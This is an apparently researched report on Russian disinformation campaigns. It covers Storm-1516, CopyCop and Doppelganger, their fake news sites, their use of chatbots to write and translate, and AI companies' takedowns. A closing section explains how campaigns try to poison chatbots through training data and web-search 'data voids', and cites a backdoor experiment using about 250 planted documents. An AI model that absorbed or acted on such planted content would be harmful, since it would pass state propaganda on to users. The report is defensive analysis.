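The Dubai video imitated a report by the Saudi-based network Al Arabiya. It was online by 4 June 2025, and Russian Telegram channels began spreading it the next day. RFE/RL concludes from the leak that SDA was linked to the campaign. Baker and Bengani are more cautious, attributing the story to Storm-1516, which researchers usually track separately from Doppelganger, and describing SDA as following its success. Researchers at gnidaproject are certain that Storm-1516's own team wrote the report.

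All three readings rest on largely the same material. The internal report looks like more than media monitoring, because its compilers could tell the project's contractors from other people who shared the story, which an outside observer normally couldn't do. According to gnidaproject, Zakharova also passed a report on the Zelenskyy campaign to a contact called "Edward Bernays". The files are therefore good evidence that people working with the Presidential Administration helped to spread the story and reported the results to it. They don't establish who made the video. They also don't name the contractors, so they don't show that any particular blogger took Russian money.

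A different kind of outside evidence supports the leak's account of one operation. In September 2025, someone left pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. A Serbian court later convicted three men and found that they had acted on instructions from "structures" of Russian intelligence. An internal report in the leak includes photographs of the heads taken before the attack. Laine and colleagues say these photographs had never appeared in public, so a forger without access to the attackers would have struggled to produce them.

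The court named Russian intelligence, while the files point to SDA and the Presidential Administration. gnidaproject tries to reconcile the two by suggesting that "Edward Bernays", who discussed sabotage with Zakharova, is connected to the GRU, which would mean the intelligence service and the administration were coordinating. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based mainly on similar operations that other sources have attributed to GRU officers, and nobody has publicly identified the person behind the alias.

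### How hacking joins influence

In a hack-and-leak operation, spies publish stolen material that they would normally keep secret. The hacking group COLDRIVER did this in 2022 with its British leak site. Sadowski and Wahlstrom attribute both the theft and the leak to COLDRIVER, but their June 2026 post doesn't include the technical evidence. Victims find such leaks awkward to answer. If the documents are real, readers may care more about their contents than about who stole them, and if the thieves have altered some, the victims have to confirm parts of the leak to dispute the rest.

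Hacktivist personas provide another way to publish stolen data. Google links two of them, XakNet Team and Solntsepek, to APT44, the GRU hacking group. XakNet presented itself as a group of patriotic hackers. When Mandiant attributed its activities to the GRU, the persona mocked the researchers and continued operating, without admitting or clearly denying the link. Solntsepek began as a Telegram channel that published people's private information, and later claimed to have carried out cyber espionage. Another persona, JokerDNR, promoted it at both stages. A genuine sympathiser might have done the same, so the promotion by itself is weak evidence of who controlled either account.

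It is harder to tell who runs NoName057(16). The group has attacked the Winter Olympics in Italy, the French National Assembly, and transport and other infrastructure in Germany. Sadowski and Wahlstrom don't name a sponsor, and the group's targets and slogans alone couldn't prove that it has one.

It is doubtful that PalachPro even carried out the hack it claimed in February 2026. The group posted screenshots to support its claim that it had breached a Ukrainian government portal, but Ukrainian officials had previously explained that the portal doesn't store the kind of data the group said it had taken. Google's analysts think the post was probably meant to make people believe in a more serious breach than had occurred, which it could do whether or not the hackers had got in.

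RT has reported or alleged links to both Russian intelligence services and hacktivists. The US government brought criminal charges over Tenet, the Tennessee media company, and also alleged in sanctions in late 2024 that RT had itself run covert influence operations, some of them for Russian intelligence services. RT employees also reportedly dealt with members of RaHDit, a self-proclaimed hacktivist group that claims to work with several others. Those contacts may have been ordinary reporting, so they show less than the sanctions allege. If the allegation about the intelligence services is right, the Russian state has used a broadcaster it openly funds for the same deniable work it gives to contractors and invented hackers.

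## How do the fake news sites work?

An anonymous post accusing a president of a crime is easy to dismiss, but one that links to a newspaper article is more convincing because readers assume that a reporter checked the story and an editor approved it. Doppelganger exploits this assumption by copying the websites of real newspapers, and CopyCop by inventing newspapers.

### Copying a newspaper or inventing one

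Doppelganger's operators copy a real outlet's logo and layout and insert an article of their own. They publish the page at an address that closely resembles the real one, often with only the ending changed, a trick known as typosquatting. Few people would find the page by accident, so the operators have to bring readers to it. The FBI's affidavit describes invented social media users who posted links to the copies.

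A fake site that copies a real newspaper benefits from the newspaper's reputation immediately. But the newspaper can quickly confirm that it never published the article and can complain to the company hosting the site.

An invented outlet can stay online longer than a copy of a real one, because there is no original to compare it with and no owner to complain. But nobody has heard of it, so CopyCop's operators choose names that sound local or familiar, such as Capital City Daily or Courrier France 24. Some of the names belonged to defunct local papers, according to a May 2025 study by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online.

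The operators have also taken over abandoned web addresses. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) describes two that had belonged to an Armenian news company and a travel agency until about 2019. Both reappeared in late 2025 as news sites carrying Storm-1516's stories. The operators may have wanted them because search engines tend to rank addresses with a long history higher.

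CopyCop supplies many of the sites that publish the scandal stories Storm-1516 produces. Recorded Future treats the two as one campaign. VIGINUM keeps them apart because CopyCop also publishes material for other Russian operations, including a supposed human rights group that Prigozhin founded. VIGINUM's approach seems better, since an article on a CopyCop site didn't necessarily come from Storm-1516.

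The two designs have become harder to tell apart. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) report in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense* that since July 2025 Storm-1516 has repeatedly used copies of real outlets, among them the *Daily Express* and *Le Journal du Dimanche*. CopyCop's operators had already imitated the BBC, and in June 2024 they copied the website of Emmanuel Macron's electoral coalition, but they now imitate real sites much more often.

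Building dozens of sites by hand takes time, so operators reuse parts, and investigators look for the repetition. DFRLab compared the page structure of sites linked to Storm-1516 and scored their similarity out of 100. Unrelated sites usually score below 50, but a supposedly Armenian newspaper and the supposedly Canadian *Toronto Journal* scored 88. Much of that similarity comes from a commercial design template that anyone can buy, so the score suggests a link between the sites but doesn't prove it.

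The evidence is better for another group of 18 Armenian-language sites. Their image files had random-looking names made from the same unusual set of letters and digits, which DFRLab didn't find on any of 43 other Armenian outlets. On 13 May 2026, the same picture appeared on 15 of the sites within about 45 minutes. That is hard to explain unless one person or program was supplying them all, though the supplier can't be identified from the pictures.

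### How AI fills the pages

The operators surround the planted stories with ordinary news, sport and entertainment, because a site with only planted stories would look suspicious. They take articles from genuine outlets and have a language model rewrite them, sometimes with a pro-Russian slant. Recorded Future (2024) reports that by mid-2024 their sources ranged from the *New York Post* and Breitbart to the Russian state outlets TASS and RT. Its analysts also found more than 1,000 invented journalist profiles on 120 new sites.

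Nobody seems to check the results carefully. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) reproduces a passage from an American-themed site with the chatbot's disclaimer that it can't visit websites and that its knowledge ends in January 2023. The operators don't always proofread even the planted stories, which they most want people to believe. In June 2025 a site called Silver City News published a planted "exclusive" about Russian plans for a huge attack on Ukraine. The article ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary".

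The sites may have relied on commercial chatbots at first, but Recorded Future thinks they now very likely run models on their own servers, where no AI company can monitor their use. The evidence centres on John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer in Moscow. At a round table there in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased against Russian news and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's freely downloadable Llama model, meaning one altered to refuse fewer requests. In a French television interview, his screen showed a program that calls software for running such models locally.

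The evidence that the operators host their own model is much stronger than the evidence for which model they use. Recorded Future's analysts suggest two small, popular versions of Llama 3, partly because the January 2023 cutoff in the leftover text is close to the model's real cutoff of March 2023. But models often give the wrong date for their own cutoff, and a version's popularity doesn't show that these operators downloaded it.

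Running their own model also has a drawback, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. In several of the leftover passages, the chatbot fails to return an article in the format the operators had asked for.

Fluent Armenian articles from 2026 contained a different kind of leftover. DFRLab found Russian words in the middle of sentences, including the Russian word for "headquarters" with a correct Armenian ending. A person writing in Armenian would be unlikely to make that mistake. The obvious explanation is automatic translation from Russian, which the researchers suspect but have not confirmed.

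### How many sites are there?

In September 2025, Recorded Future reported at least 200 new CopyCop sites since January. France was the main target, with 141 sites, followed by the United States with 35. Others targeted Canada and Armenia. A group called Truefact posed as a fact-checking organisation and published in languages including Swahili and Turkish. In February, the company had reported another 94 sites aimed at Germany, which brought the total for the year to about 300.

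The German sites make the growth in 2025 look a little faster than it was. VIGINUM found that the operators registered more than a hundred German addresses between 19 November 2024 and 5 January 2025, and most of the 94 German sites are probably among them. VIGINUM's total of 293 sites by March 2025 includes inactive sites and goes back to 2017, so it can't simply be added to Recorded Future's.

By September 2025, only six of the 35 American-themed sites had carried an original fabricated story or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 just republished rewritten news. Recorded Future believes the operators register sites in batches and keep them in reserve until they need one.

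The main figures for 2026 cover stories rather than sites. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, counts more than 190 fabricated stories since August 2023. In the first quarter of 2026, they appeared at twice the rate of a year earlier. AI has made it easy to fill a website, but each fake scandal still needs a plot, fake evidence and people to spread it.

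### The fake Macron emails

One of Storm-1516's most successful recent stories appeared on 4 February 2026, shortly after the US Justice Department released a new set of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The operators forged screenshots of emails from May 2017 between Epstein and a French modelling agent, Jean-Luc Brunel. The emails falsely described Macron as a frequent guest at Epstein's Paris home and implicated him in the abuse of minors. Such a large release of real files makes a forgery harder to spot, since few readers will search the files themselves. Huet and colleagues looked through the hundreds of genuine emails between the two men and found no mention of Macron.

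The operators put the story on a copy of France-Soir, at a newly registered web address that differed from the real one only in an added hyphen and the domain ending. The real France-Soir is anti-establishment and has often published false claims, so a sensational accusation would not have seemed out of place there.

The article carried the name and photograph of Victor Cousin, a 26-year-old reporter who works for a different newspaper, *Le Parisien*. According to The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026), the operators had created 91 earlier fake articles under his name to make him look like an established author.

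They also made a video styled as a news report. A French government source said the first account to post it on X had ties to Storm-1516 (Irish and Lo Nostro, 2026, *Pro-Russia disinformation falsely links Macron to Epstein, French government source says*). A pro-Russian account that the campaign often uses to reach French speakers then shared the story, followed by accounts that VIGINUM believes were paid. Neither the accounts' names nor proof of payment is public.

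VIGINUM detected the operation on the day it started. At 1:22 the next morning, NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false news, messaged Cousin to ask about the article. The fake site disappeared later that day after the real France-Soir complained. Kyiv Post's *France Detects Russia-linked Epstein Smear Attempt Against Macron* reports that the French foreign ministry denied the story on X and that Cousin went to the police.

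The story had over a million views by the time the site closed. Huet and colleagues later counted 38,000 posts on X with 20.4 million views. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the difference suggests that most people saw the claim after the site had closed. The operators needed the site only long enough to give the first posts something to show. Irish and Lo Nostro found that the video was still on X on 6 February.

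None of these reports names a prominent commentator who took the Macron story seriously, but public figures have spread other stories. On 25 June 2026 the former British MP Andrew Bridgen posted a fake video about the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and NewsGuard recorded 1.1 million views within a day. This example is less certain because one group of researchers describes the link to Storm-1516 only as "likely". A firmer example is the 2023 claim that President Zelenskyy's associates had bought two yachts for $75 million, which JD Vance, then a senator, repeated when explaining his opposition to more aid for Ukraine.

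### Borrowed names and hired faces

Many stories rely on a supposed witness instead of forged documents. On 26 November 2025, a fake *Daily Express* site claimed that Merz had badly injured an airport worker while piloting his private plane in England. In the story's video, a man calling himself James Okafor said he was the victim. A manager at the airport told Huet and colleagues that there had been no such accident and no such employee. The story had 7.8 million views in its first four days.

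This article also carried the name of a real journalist from a different newspaper, the *Daily Mail*. Since June 2025 the campaign has used the names of at least eight French journalists besides Cousin, from outlets including *Le Monde* and France 24. In 2024 its operators mostly invented reporters. A stolen name works better than an invented one because a reader who searches for it finds a real person with real articles, but that person can deny having written the story.

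The witnesses in the fake stories are often hired amateurs. VIGINUM examined 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and 5 March 2025, and concluded that more than half had used people recruited to read a voice-over or play a part. A supposed employee of Cartier in New York said Ukraine's first lady had spent more than $1 million there, but the speaker was apparently a student who had lived in St Petersburg. One French-speaking man appeared in three operations, in one of them as a reporter investigating Zelenskyy's property.

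Luxury purchases are the campaign's most common theme. Fourteen of the 77 operations accused Zelenskyy or people close to him of buying luxuries such as a casino in Cyprus and Hitler's old car. In all, 35 operations attacked Ukraine, while the other 42 targeted Western politicians, elections and events, or exiled Russian dissidents.

Storm-1516's operators published first through throwaway social media accounts in 45 of the 77 operations and through CopyCop's sites or accounts in at least 18. In at least half of cases, they then placed the story in a foreign news outlet, often in Africa or the Middle East, so that others could cite it as foreign reporting. At least seven of these articles carried a label like "sponsored". One outlet, The South African, admitted that a middleman had paid it about €620 to run a false story about 1.9 million Kenyan workers moving to Germany. An American influencer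 also admitted taking $100 for a post.

These admissions make it quite plausible that payment is common, as VIGINUM believes, though the agency infers most of the payments from how the accounts and outlets behave. Its sample also includes only operations that somebody noticed, so it probably leaves out stories that failed completely, which would make the method look more reliable than it is.

The operators sometimes cite their own sites as sources. In June 2025, a site posing as Armenia's Green Party accused a French energy company of planning to bury nuclear waste in an Armenian national park. It attributed the claim to "French media reports", but the link led to Courrier France 24, another CopyCop site.

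More recently, stories have surfaced in outlets with real audiences. More than half of the 2025 and 2026 stories about Armenia that DFRLab analysed first appeared in established Turkish media, and X accounts then presented them as "Turkish media reports". DFRLab found no technical links between the Turkish outlets and did not establish that any knowingly took part. An editor may have been paid to run a story, or may have run it because it suited the outlet's politics.

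The operators use different platforms to reach foreign and local readers. *Disinformation update*, by Gnida Project, reports that in Hungary they promoted English-language sites on X and used Facebook advertisements to send local people to sites in Hungarian. It found a similar pattern in Armenia. In a sample of 15 Armenian campaigns, 91% of the posts on X were in English, and DFRLab concluded that the main aim was to shape foreign opinion of Armenia. However, a study of X would miss most of the material meant for Armenians, and the 18 Armenian-language sites suggest that there was plenty of it.

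### Dougan and Russian military intelligence

Dougan, a former deputy sheriff in Florida, fled to Russia in 2016. The technical evidence that he is behind CopyCop is strong. CopyCop's early sites shared a few servers with his personal projects, including a shop for computer equipment, and in 2025 Recorded Future found the same overlap on a server in Russia. VIGINUM holds him responsible for registering and maintaining the sites, and says he may also help make the stories.

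When Huet and colleagues asked Dougan about Storm-1516 in February 2026, he said, "Storm? Never heard of it." Microsoft coined the name, so he could run the sites without using it. He has also blamed a former associate for some of the addresses. More importantly, he says he has no links to the Russian government. Russia awarded him a state medal in December 2025, the month the EU sanctioned him, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. The medal shows official approval but doesn't prove that he took orders from the government.

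The evidence of orders comes mainly from more than 150 documents that *The Washington Post* obtained from a European intelligence service and reviewed in 2024. They show payments to Dougan from Yury Khoroshenky, allegedly an officer in the GRU's Unit 29155, which has a record of sabotage and attempted assassinations. Both men reportedly met often with Valery Korovin, who runs a Moscow think tank called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. Gnida Project writes in *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE* that it had seriously doubted the think tank's involvement until the *Post* published its report. The US Treasury has since said that the GRU supported the think tank's work.

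VIGINUM searched for evidence itself and found a Yury Timofeyevich Khoroshevsky, deputy director of the think tank, listed alongside Dougan and Korovin in the programme of an October 2022 Moscow conference. Leaked Russian data listed a Yury Timofeyevich Khoroshenky at the address of the GRU's headquarters. The surnames differ, but the *Post* reported that the officer uses both. These findings support the documents but rely on matching names, and in 2025 VIGINUM said it could not confirm that Khoroshenky or his unit had directly run Storm-1516.

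Later accounts are less cautious. In April 2026, The Economist cited VIGINUM as saying the GRU runs the campaign. Either the agency has learned more or the magazine simplified its position. Ukrainian intelligence also says Unit 29155 paid for the servers and AI tools. This matches the *Post*'s documents, but Ukraine is the campaign's main target, and Meduza mentions no records that would prove the claim.

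Storm-1516 also shows traces of the Internet Research Agency, Prigozhin's old troll factory. Microsoft considers Storm-1516 an offshoot of the agency, and VIGINUM found that at least 17 of the foreign outlets that carried the campaign's stories had earlier published material for Prigozhin's operation. In two cases Storm-1516 promoted websites that the older operation had set up only days before, which would have required coordination. VIGINUM suggests that some of Prigozhin's people and methods passed to the new campaign in the reorganisation after his death on 23 August 2023. But the first story on VIGINUM's list, about a villa in Egypt, dates from 20 August, so some of the cooperation may have begun before he died.

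## What do the operators use AI for?

Russian operators use AI to rewrite articles for fake news sites, translate posts, imitate journalists' voices, draft employment contracts and write progress reports for their bosses. Most of the evidence comes from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models). These companies occasionally publish reports on operators they have caught and banned.

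### What the AI companies can see

AI companies see an operation's early stages better than its results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) explains that the company's investigators lose sight of the material once it leaves Claude, and then depend on public sources and other companies to learn what happened to it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that influence operators were using AI for research, writing and localisation (adapting material for another country). They had also asked it for help with articles and code. Google's analysts had not found any of the resulting material in circulation, but the operators may still have published it undetected, because a translated or edited text is hard to match with the original.

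Each company also sees only how its own models are used, and none can monitor operators who run open-weight (freely downloadable) models themselves, as CopyCop's operators very likely do. The companies' reports may therefore miss some of the heaviest users.

A less obvious bias is that the published cases probably give too much prominence to paperwork and too little to routine translation, because paperwork looks more suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a grey zone of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text or creating a website. A propagandist's request to translate an article looks much the same as a student's, while a request to improve a report about a covert campaign is far more incriminating. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most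 notable and novel ones rather than typical ones.

### Planning and research

Sadowski and Wahlstrom list planning as one of the operators' uses of AI, but the Russian cases that OpenAI and Anthropic published between August and October 2026 contain little evidence of it. In one case, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce material for a local radio station. The operator supplied the topics and talking points, and reused the same templates and standing instructions. Anthropic concludes that most of the planning took place before anyone typed a prompt. But the operator also repeatedly tracked opposition politicians and updated the information held on them, which is closer to research.

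Operators from other countries have gone further. Three users working for Iranian state propaganda institutions had Claude write doctrine manuals and campaign plans. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a system for targeting Malaysian voters in each of the country's 222 constituencies. Anthropic's Russian influence cases contain nothing on that scale, though Russian planners could do the same, perhaps with models that no Western company monitors.

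### Writing and translation

The companies have much better evidence that operators use AI to write. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users prepared material for Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the state news agency RIA Novosti published them. Other outlets then repeated the stories, so the outlets seemed to confirm one another's reporting.

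Another user, a contractor, wrote in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service and for a Telegram channel that posed as independent. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to turn material from Russian newswires, the defence ministry and the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, into screen captions, headlines and voice-over scripts. At least one of these aired. Anthropic's investigators also found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly.

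Many honest journalists use AI to translate articles and write headlines, but these users applied it deceptively. In one of the state media cases, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Anthropic has high confidence that the material went to Russian state media, but it can't tell what share of those outlets' output involved Claude.

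Other operators wanted to sound like locals. OpenAI called its February 2026 case about Rybar, the pro-war Telegram network, "Fish Food". According to UNITED24 Media's *OpenAI Disrupts Russia-Linked ChatGPT Misuse*, the users produced posts in Russian, English and Spanish, some of which appeared on Rybar's own accounts.

In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a group of users promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. They wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues to their nationality. One of them also produced German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which routinely criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government.

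The same network made careless language mistakes elsewhere. An article on the institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Someone had probably put a Slavic text through a translation program. A Telegram channel posing as an American outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". A language model can easily fix such mistakes, but only if the operators use it for every sentence that readers will see.

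Fluency probably matters most when an editor has to accept a text, and the best example is an Iranian operation. OpenAI found almost 100 articles that the operation had placed with small and medium-sized outlets under seven invented names. The operators had used ChatGPT to polish the articles and the pitches to editors. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago.

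### Images, voices and video

Operation Overload now seems to copy the voices of real journalists as well as the logos of their employers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found videos that begin with part of a genuine news report, to which the operators had added a montage with a voice-over that sounds like the same journalist. Viewers who have just watched the real person speak have little reason to suspect that the speaker has changed. Google's analysts suspect the operators used voice cloning, in which AI produces speech in a real person's voice. Their evidence is mainly how closely the voices match.

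Overload's output has also grown. CheckFirst, a Finnish research company, counted 230 items between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025. The monthly average rose from about 19 to about 65. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* links the "content explosion" to free AI tools. This is plausible, but more staff, a bigger budget or a more thorough search by researchers could also have raised the count.

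Overload's operators also email the fakes to newsrooms and fact-checkers and ask whether they are real. They did not use AI to write these emails. They want a real news outlet to show the material, even with the word "FAKE" across it. Researchers estimate that the operators sent up to 170,000 of the emails to more than 240 recipients after September 2024, an average of up to about 700 each.

A Russian operation called Stop News, by contrast, seems to have responded to exposure by using fewer AI images. It used them unusually heavily at first, but after Meta and OpenAI published reports on the operation, OpenAI saw far fewer requests for images. The users now asked mainly for text, including scripts for short videos in the style of news reports. VIGINUM also observed that the use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since the reports, which suggests that the operators had not simply moved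 to another company's image generator.

Analysts who map the front line in Ukraine rely partly on footage whose location they can confirm. Since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers had been slipping into areas to raise flags on camera, so that Russia would appear to have captured them. According to ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, Russian sources now also use AI to insert soldiers with flags into footage of places that no soldiers have reached. An altered video can replace a dangerous mission, and the sources mix these clips with genuine ones.

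The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington observed at least 35 suspected cases between 1 June and 30 August 2026, or nearly three a week. View counts would be a poor measure of their success, because if one clip persuades a respected map-maker to move the front line on a map, everyone who uses that map will see the false claim.

### Personas and front organisations

The operators behind the Burke Institute mostly stole biographies and research papers for its supposed experts, although AI can write both in minutes. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles linked to these experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

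The website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the website also listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. One article about migration carried the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. One of the article's real authors is Kate Hooper, so somebody may have confused the two.

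The stolen articles made the institute look respectable. It could then promote its own "sovereignty index", which portrayed Russia favourably, along with polemical reports on France, Germany, the EU and the United States. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts advertising the site, and one of them had it design logos for a dozen Telegram channels. ChatGPT didn't write the articles or the reports, although the operators may have used another model for the reports. Copying real scholars' articles made sense because it was free and an editor had already checked them.

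OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it couldn't establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

Another front relied on paid staff. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America that it called "Dark Clark". The operators apparently used an invented woman, "Mia Clark", to control an organisation, the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and recruited local people to do its research. The available evidence suggests that these recruits worked in good faith and did not know the project was Russian.

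Much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees' own work. A chatbot could have written reports more cheaply, but employees could also meet experts in person and sincerely vouch for their employer. The operators did use ChatGPT for some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. According to Antoniuk, some of these circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

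### Internal administration

The Dark Clark operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior. NPR says fakes made up less than half of the work.

One report describes a hoax in Peru, where the operators claimed to have posed as Lima's education authority in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering Poland. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five of the Breakout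 Scale, the highest category it has given to any operation it has disrupted.

The press coverage confirms an event and a reaction, but not that the operators' email caused them. OpenAI found that the same people had taken credit for other events they had nothing to do with. If their account of the Peruvian hoax is true, they succeeded by using one convincing email and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians, which they could have done without AI.

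The operator in Bangui used Claude to manage staff at Radio Lengo Songo, a radio station that the Wagner mercenary group created and funded in 2017, according to the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Claude drafted job descriptions, a dismissal procedure and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator then used it to score journalists' articles and recommend which journalists to keep or fire. Claude flagged the political element in the scoring, but the operator kept it.

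Some of the work was more dangerous. The operator forged documents in the name of the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry. Claude refused another request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator used claims from anonymous sources instead.

Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a branch of Wagner's influence work that reportedly came under the SVR's control in late 2023. OpenAI did not formally attribute Dark Clark to anyone, but it also found evidence of a link to Politology. If both companies are right, the same organisation used Claude in Central Africa and ChatGPT for Latin America, both for office work.

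Linvill told NPR that the Russian "underlings" had wanted a shortcut, as other office workers do, and that taking it helped get them caught. By using the chatbot to save themselves some writing, the operators gave OpenAI a description of the operation in their own words.

### What AI changes and what it doesn't supply

AI most clearly helps operators work in more languages with fewer people. A Russian speaker can now comment in English on Substack or write for Latin American readers without hiring a translator. Anthropic's investigators say the state media users produced as much as a team of trained editorial staff normally would. But nobody outside the operations knows their budgets or working hours, so outsiders can only guess how much AI saves them.

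It is less clear whether operators use the saving to publish more. RUSI's *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare* finds that Russian actors, from people affiliated with Wagner to hacktivists, often portray AI as a way to overwhelm opponents with volume. They also worry about Western dominance of the technology, as Dougan does. But *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the contractor Two Six Technologies of pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, finds that the accounts were behaving more like humans instead of flooding the site. Their operators used AI to add visuals and translate posts.

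CopyCop and Overload have chosen volume, so both approaches are in use. The choice may depend on where the material appears. X tries to detect automated accounts and may remove one that posts constantly, whereas the owner of a website can publish a thousand articles a day without that risk.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found in February 2026, and again in May, that AI had saved influence operators labour but had not given them a breakthrough. Hackers seem to have gained more. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security software could detect its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the software no longer detected it. Influence operators have no equally quick way to test whether a post has worked.

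AI also does not provide an audience, as another of Anthropic's cases suggests. A French advertising agency with no readers of its own used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 invented news sites. It also had more than 250 fake X accounts to comment on the articles. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people.

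Fish Food offers a more direct comparison because several accounts published posts that came from a single prompt. One post drew 57 views and another more than 150,000. Differences in the writing can hardly explain so large a gap, which apparently arose because the accounts had very different followings.

| Material made with AI | Where it appeared | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from one Fish Food prompt | Several X accounts | 57 to more than 150,000 views each |
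| Burke Institute promotion | The institute's own accounts and supposed ordinary users | Usually few views |
| A state media user's post | Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel | About 2,000 views |
| Scripts from Bangui | Daily FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | No audience figure; Category Four |
| The French agency's articles | About 70 invented news sites | Little visible engagement; Category Two |

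An established outlet helps material reach people, though it doesn't guarantee a large audience, as the Sputnik Moldova post shows. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media carried the material on radio or television. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI sees a similar pattern in the 30 covert operations it has exposed over two and a half years. Those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. AI can help operators pitch to an editor, as it did for the Iranians, but they still need an outlet that already has an audience.

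## Are the campaigns also trying to influence AI chatbots?

People who ask a chatbot about Ukraine may never look at the web pages behind its answer, so a false story can reach readers who would never have visited or trusted the site that published it. Leaked planning papers show that the Social Design Agency (SDA), the contractor behind Doppelganger, hopes to use chatbots this way. Many researchers suspect that the Pravda network, which has published millions of articles that hardly anyone reads, has the same aim.

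### Two routes to a chatbot's answer

One way to influence a chatbot is through its training data, much of which comes from crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. Common Crawl, a public archive that many AI developers use, releases a new collection of roughly 2 billion pages each month. Developers filter out duplicates and poor-quality pages before training, so a planted page can take months to affect a chatbot, if it ever does.

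The other route is web search. Most chatbots can look up pages while they answer a question, so an article can affect their answers within hours of publication.

A chatbot's web searches are easier to manipulate than its training data. A planted page only has to rank among the first few results for one question, which is easy when few reliable pages cover that question (a "data void"). To have an effect through training, the page has to get past the filters and then compete with everything else in the data on the same subject.

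Search is also easier to repair, because a company can block a site immediately. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) notes that removing text a model has already absorbed may require retraining the model, at great expense. But blocking a network's sites doesn't always keep its content out. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network, according to The Decoder.

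DFRLab looked for signs that the campaigns had influenced chatbots through their training data. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if one monthly release had contained all of them, they would have made up about one page in 50,000. The researchers used a version of Meta's Llama whose training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles were published, so they could not test whether any model had learned from the pages.

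They did get that model to complete an older RT article almost word for word after giving it the opening sentence. The article was about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. The same method produced nothing from Doppelganger's main news brand, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The RT result shows only that the model had memorised the text, and it might still call the story false if asked.

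DFRLab also warns that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise a large model. That figure comes from an experiment in which planted documents taught a model to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Changing a model's answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine should be harder, because the training data already contains much genuine reporting on the war.

Openly Russian state media appear much more often in the data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 8.26 million English-language pages from them in FineWeb, a widely used set of training data. That is about 200 times the number of Pravda pages that DFRLab found, though the 8.26 million includes repeated copies. State media from all countries, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, make up less than 1% of the English data, but 7.8% of the Belarusian data and 17.8%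 of the Uyghur data.

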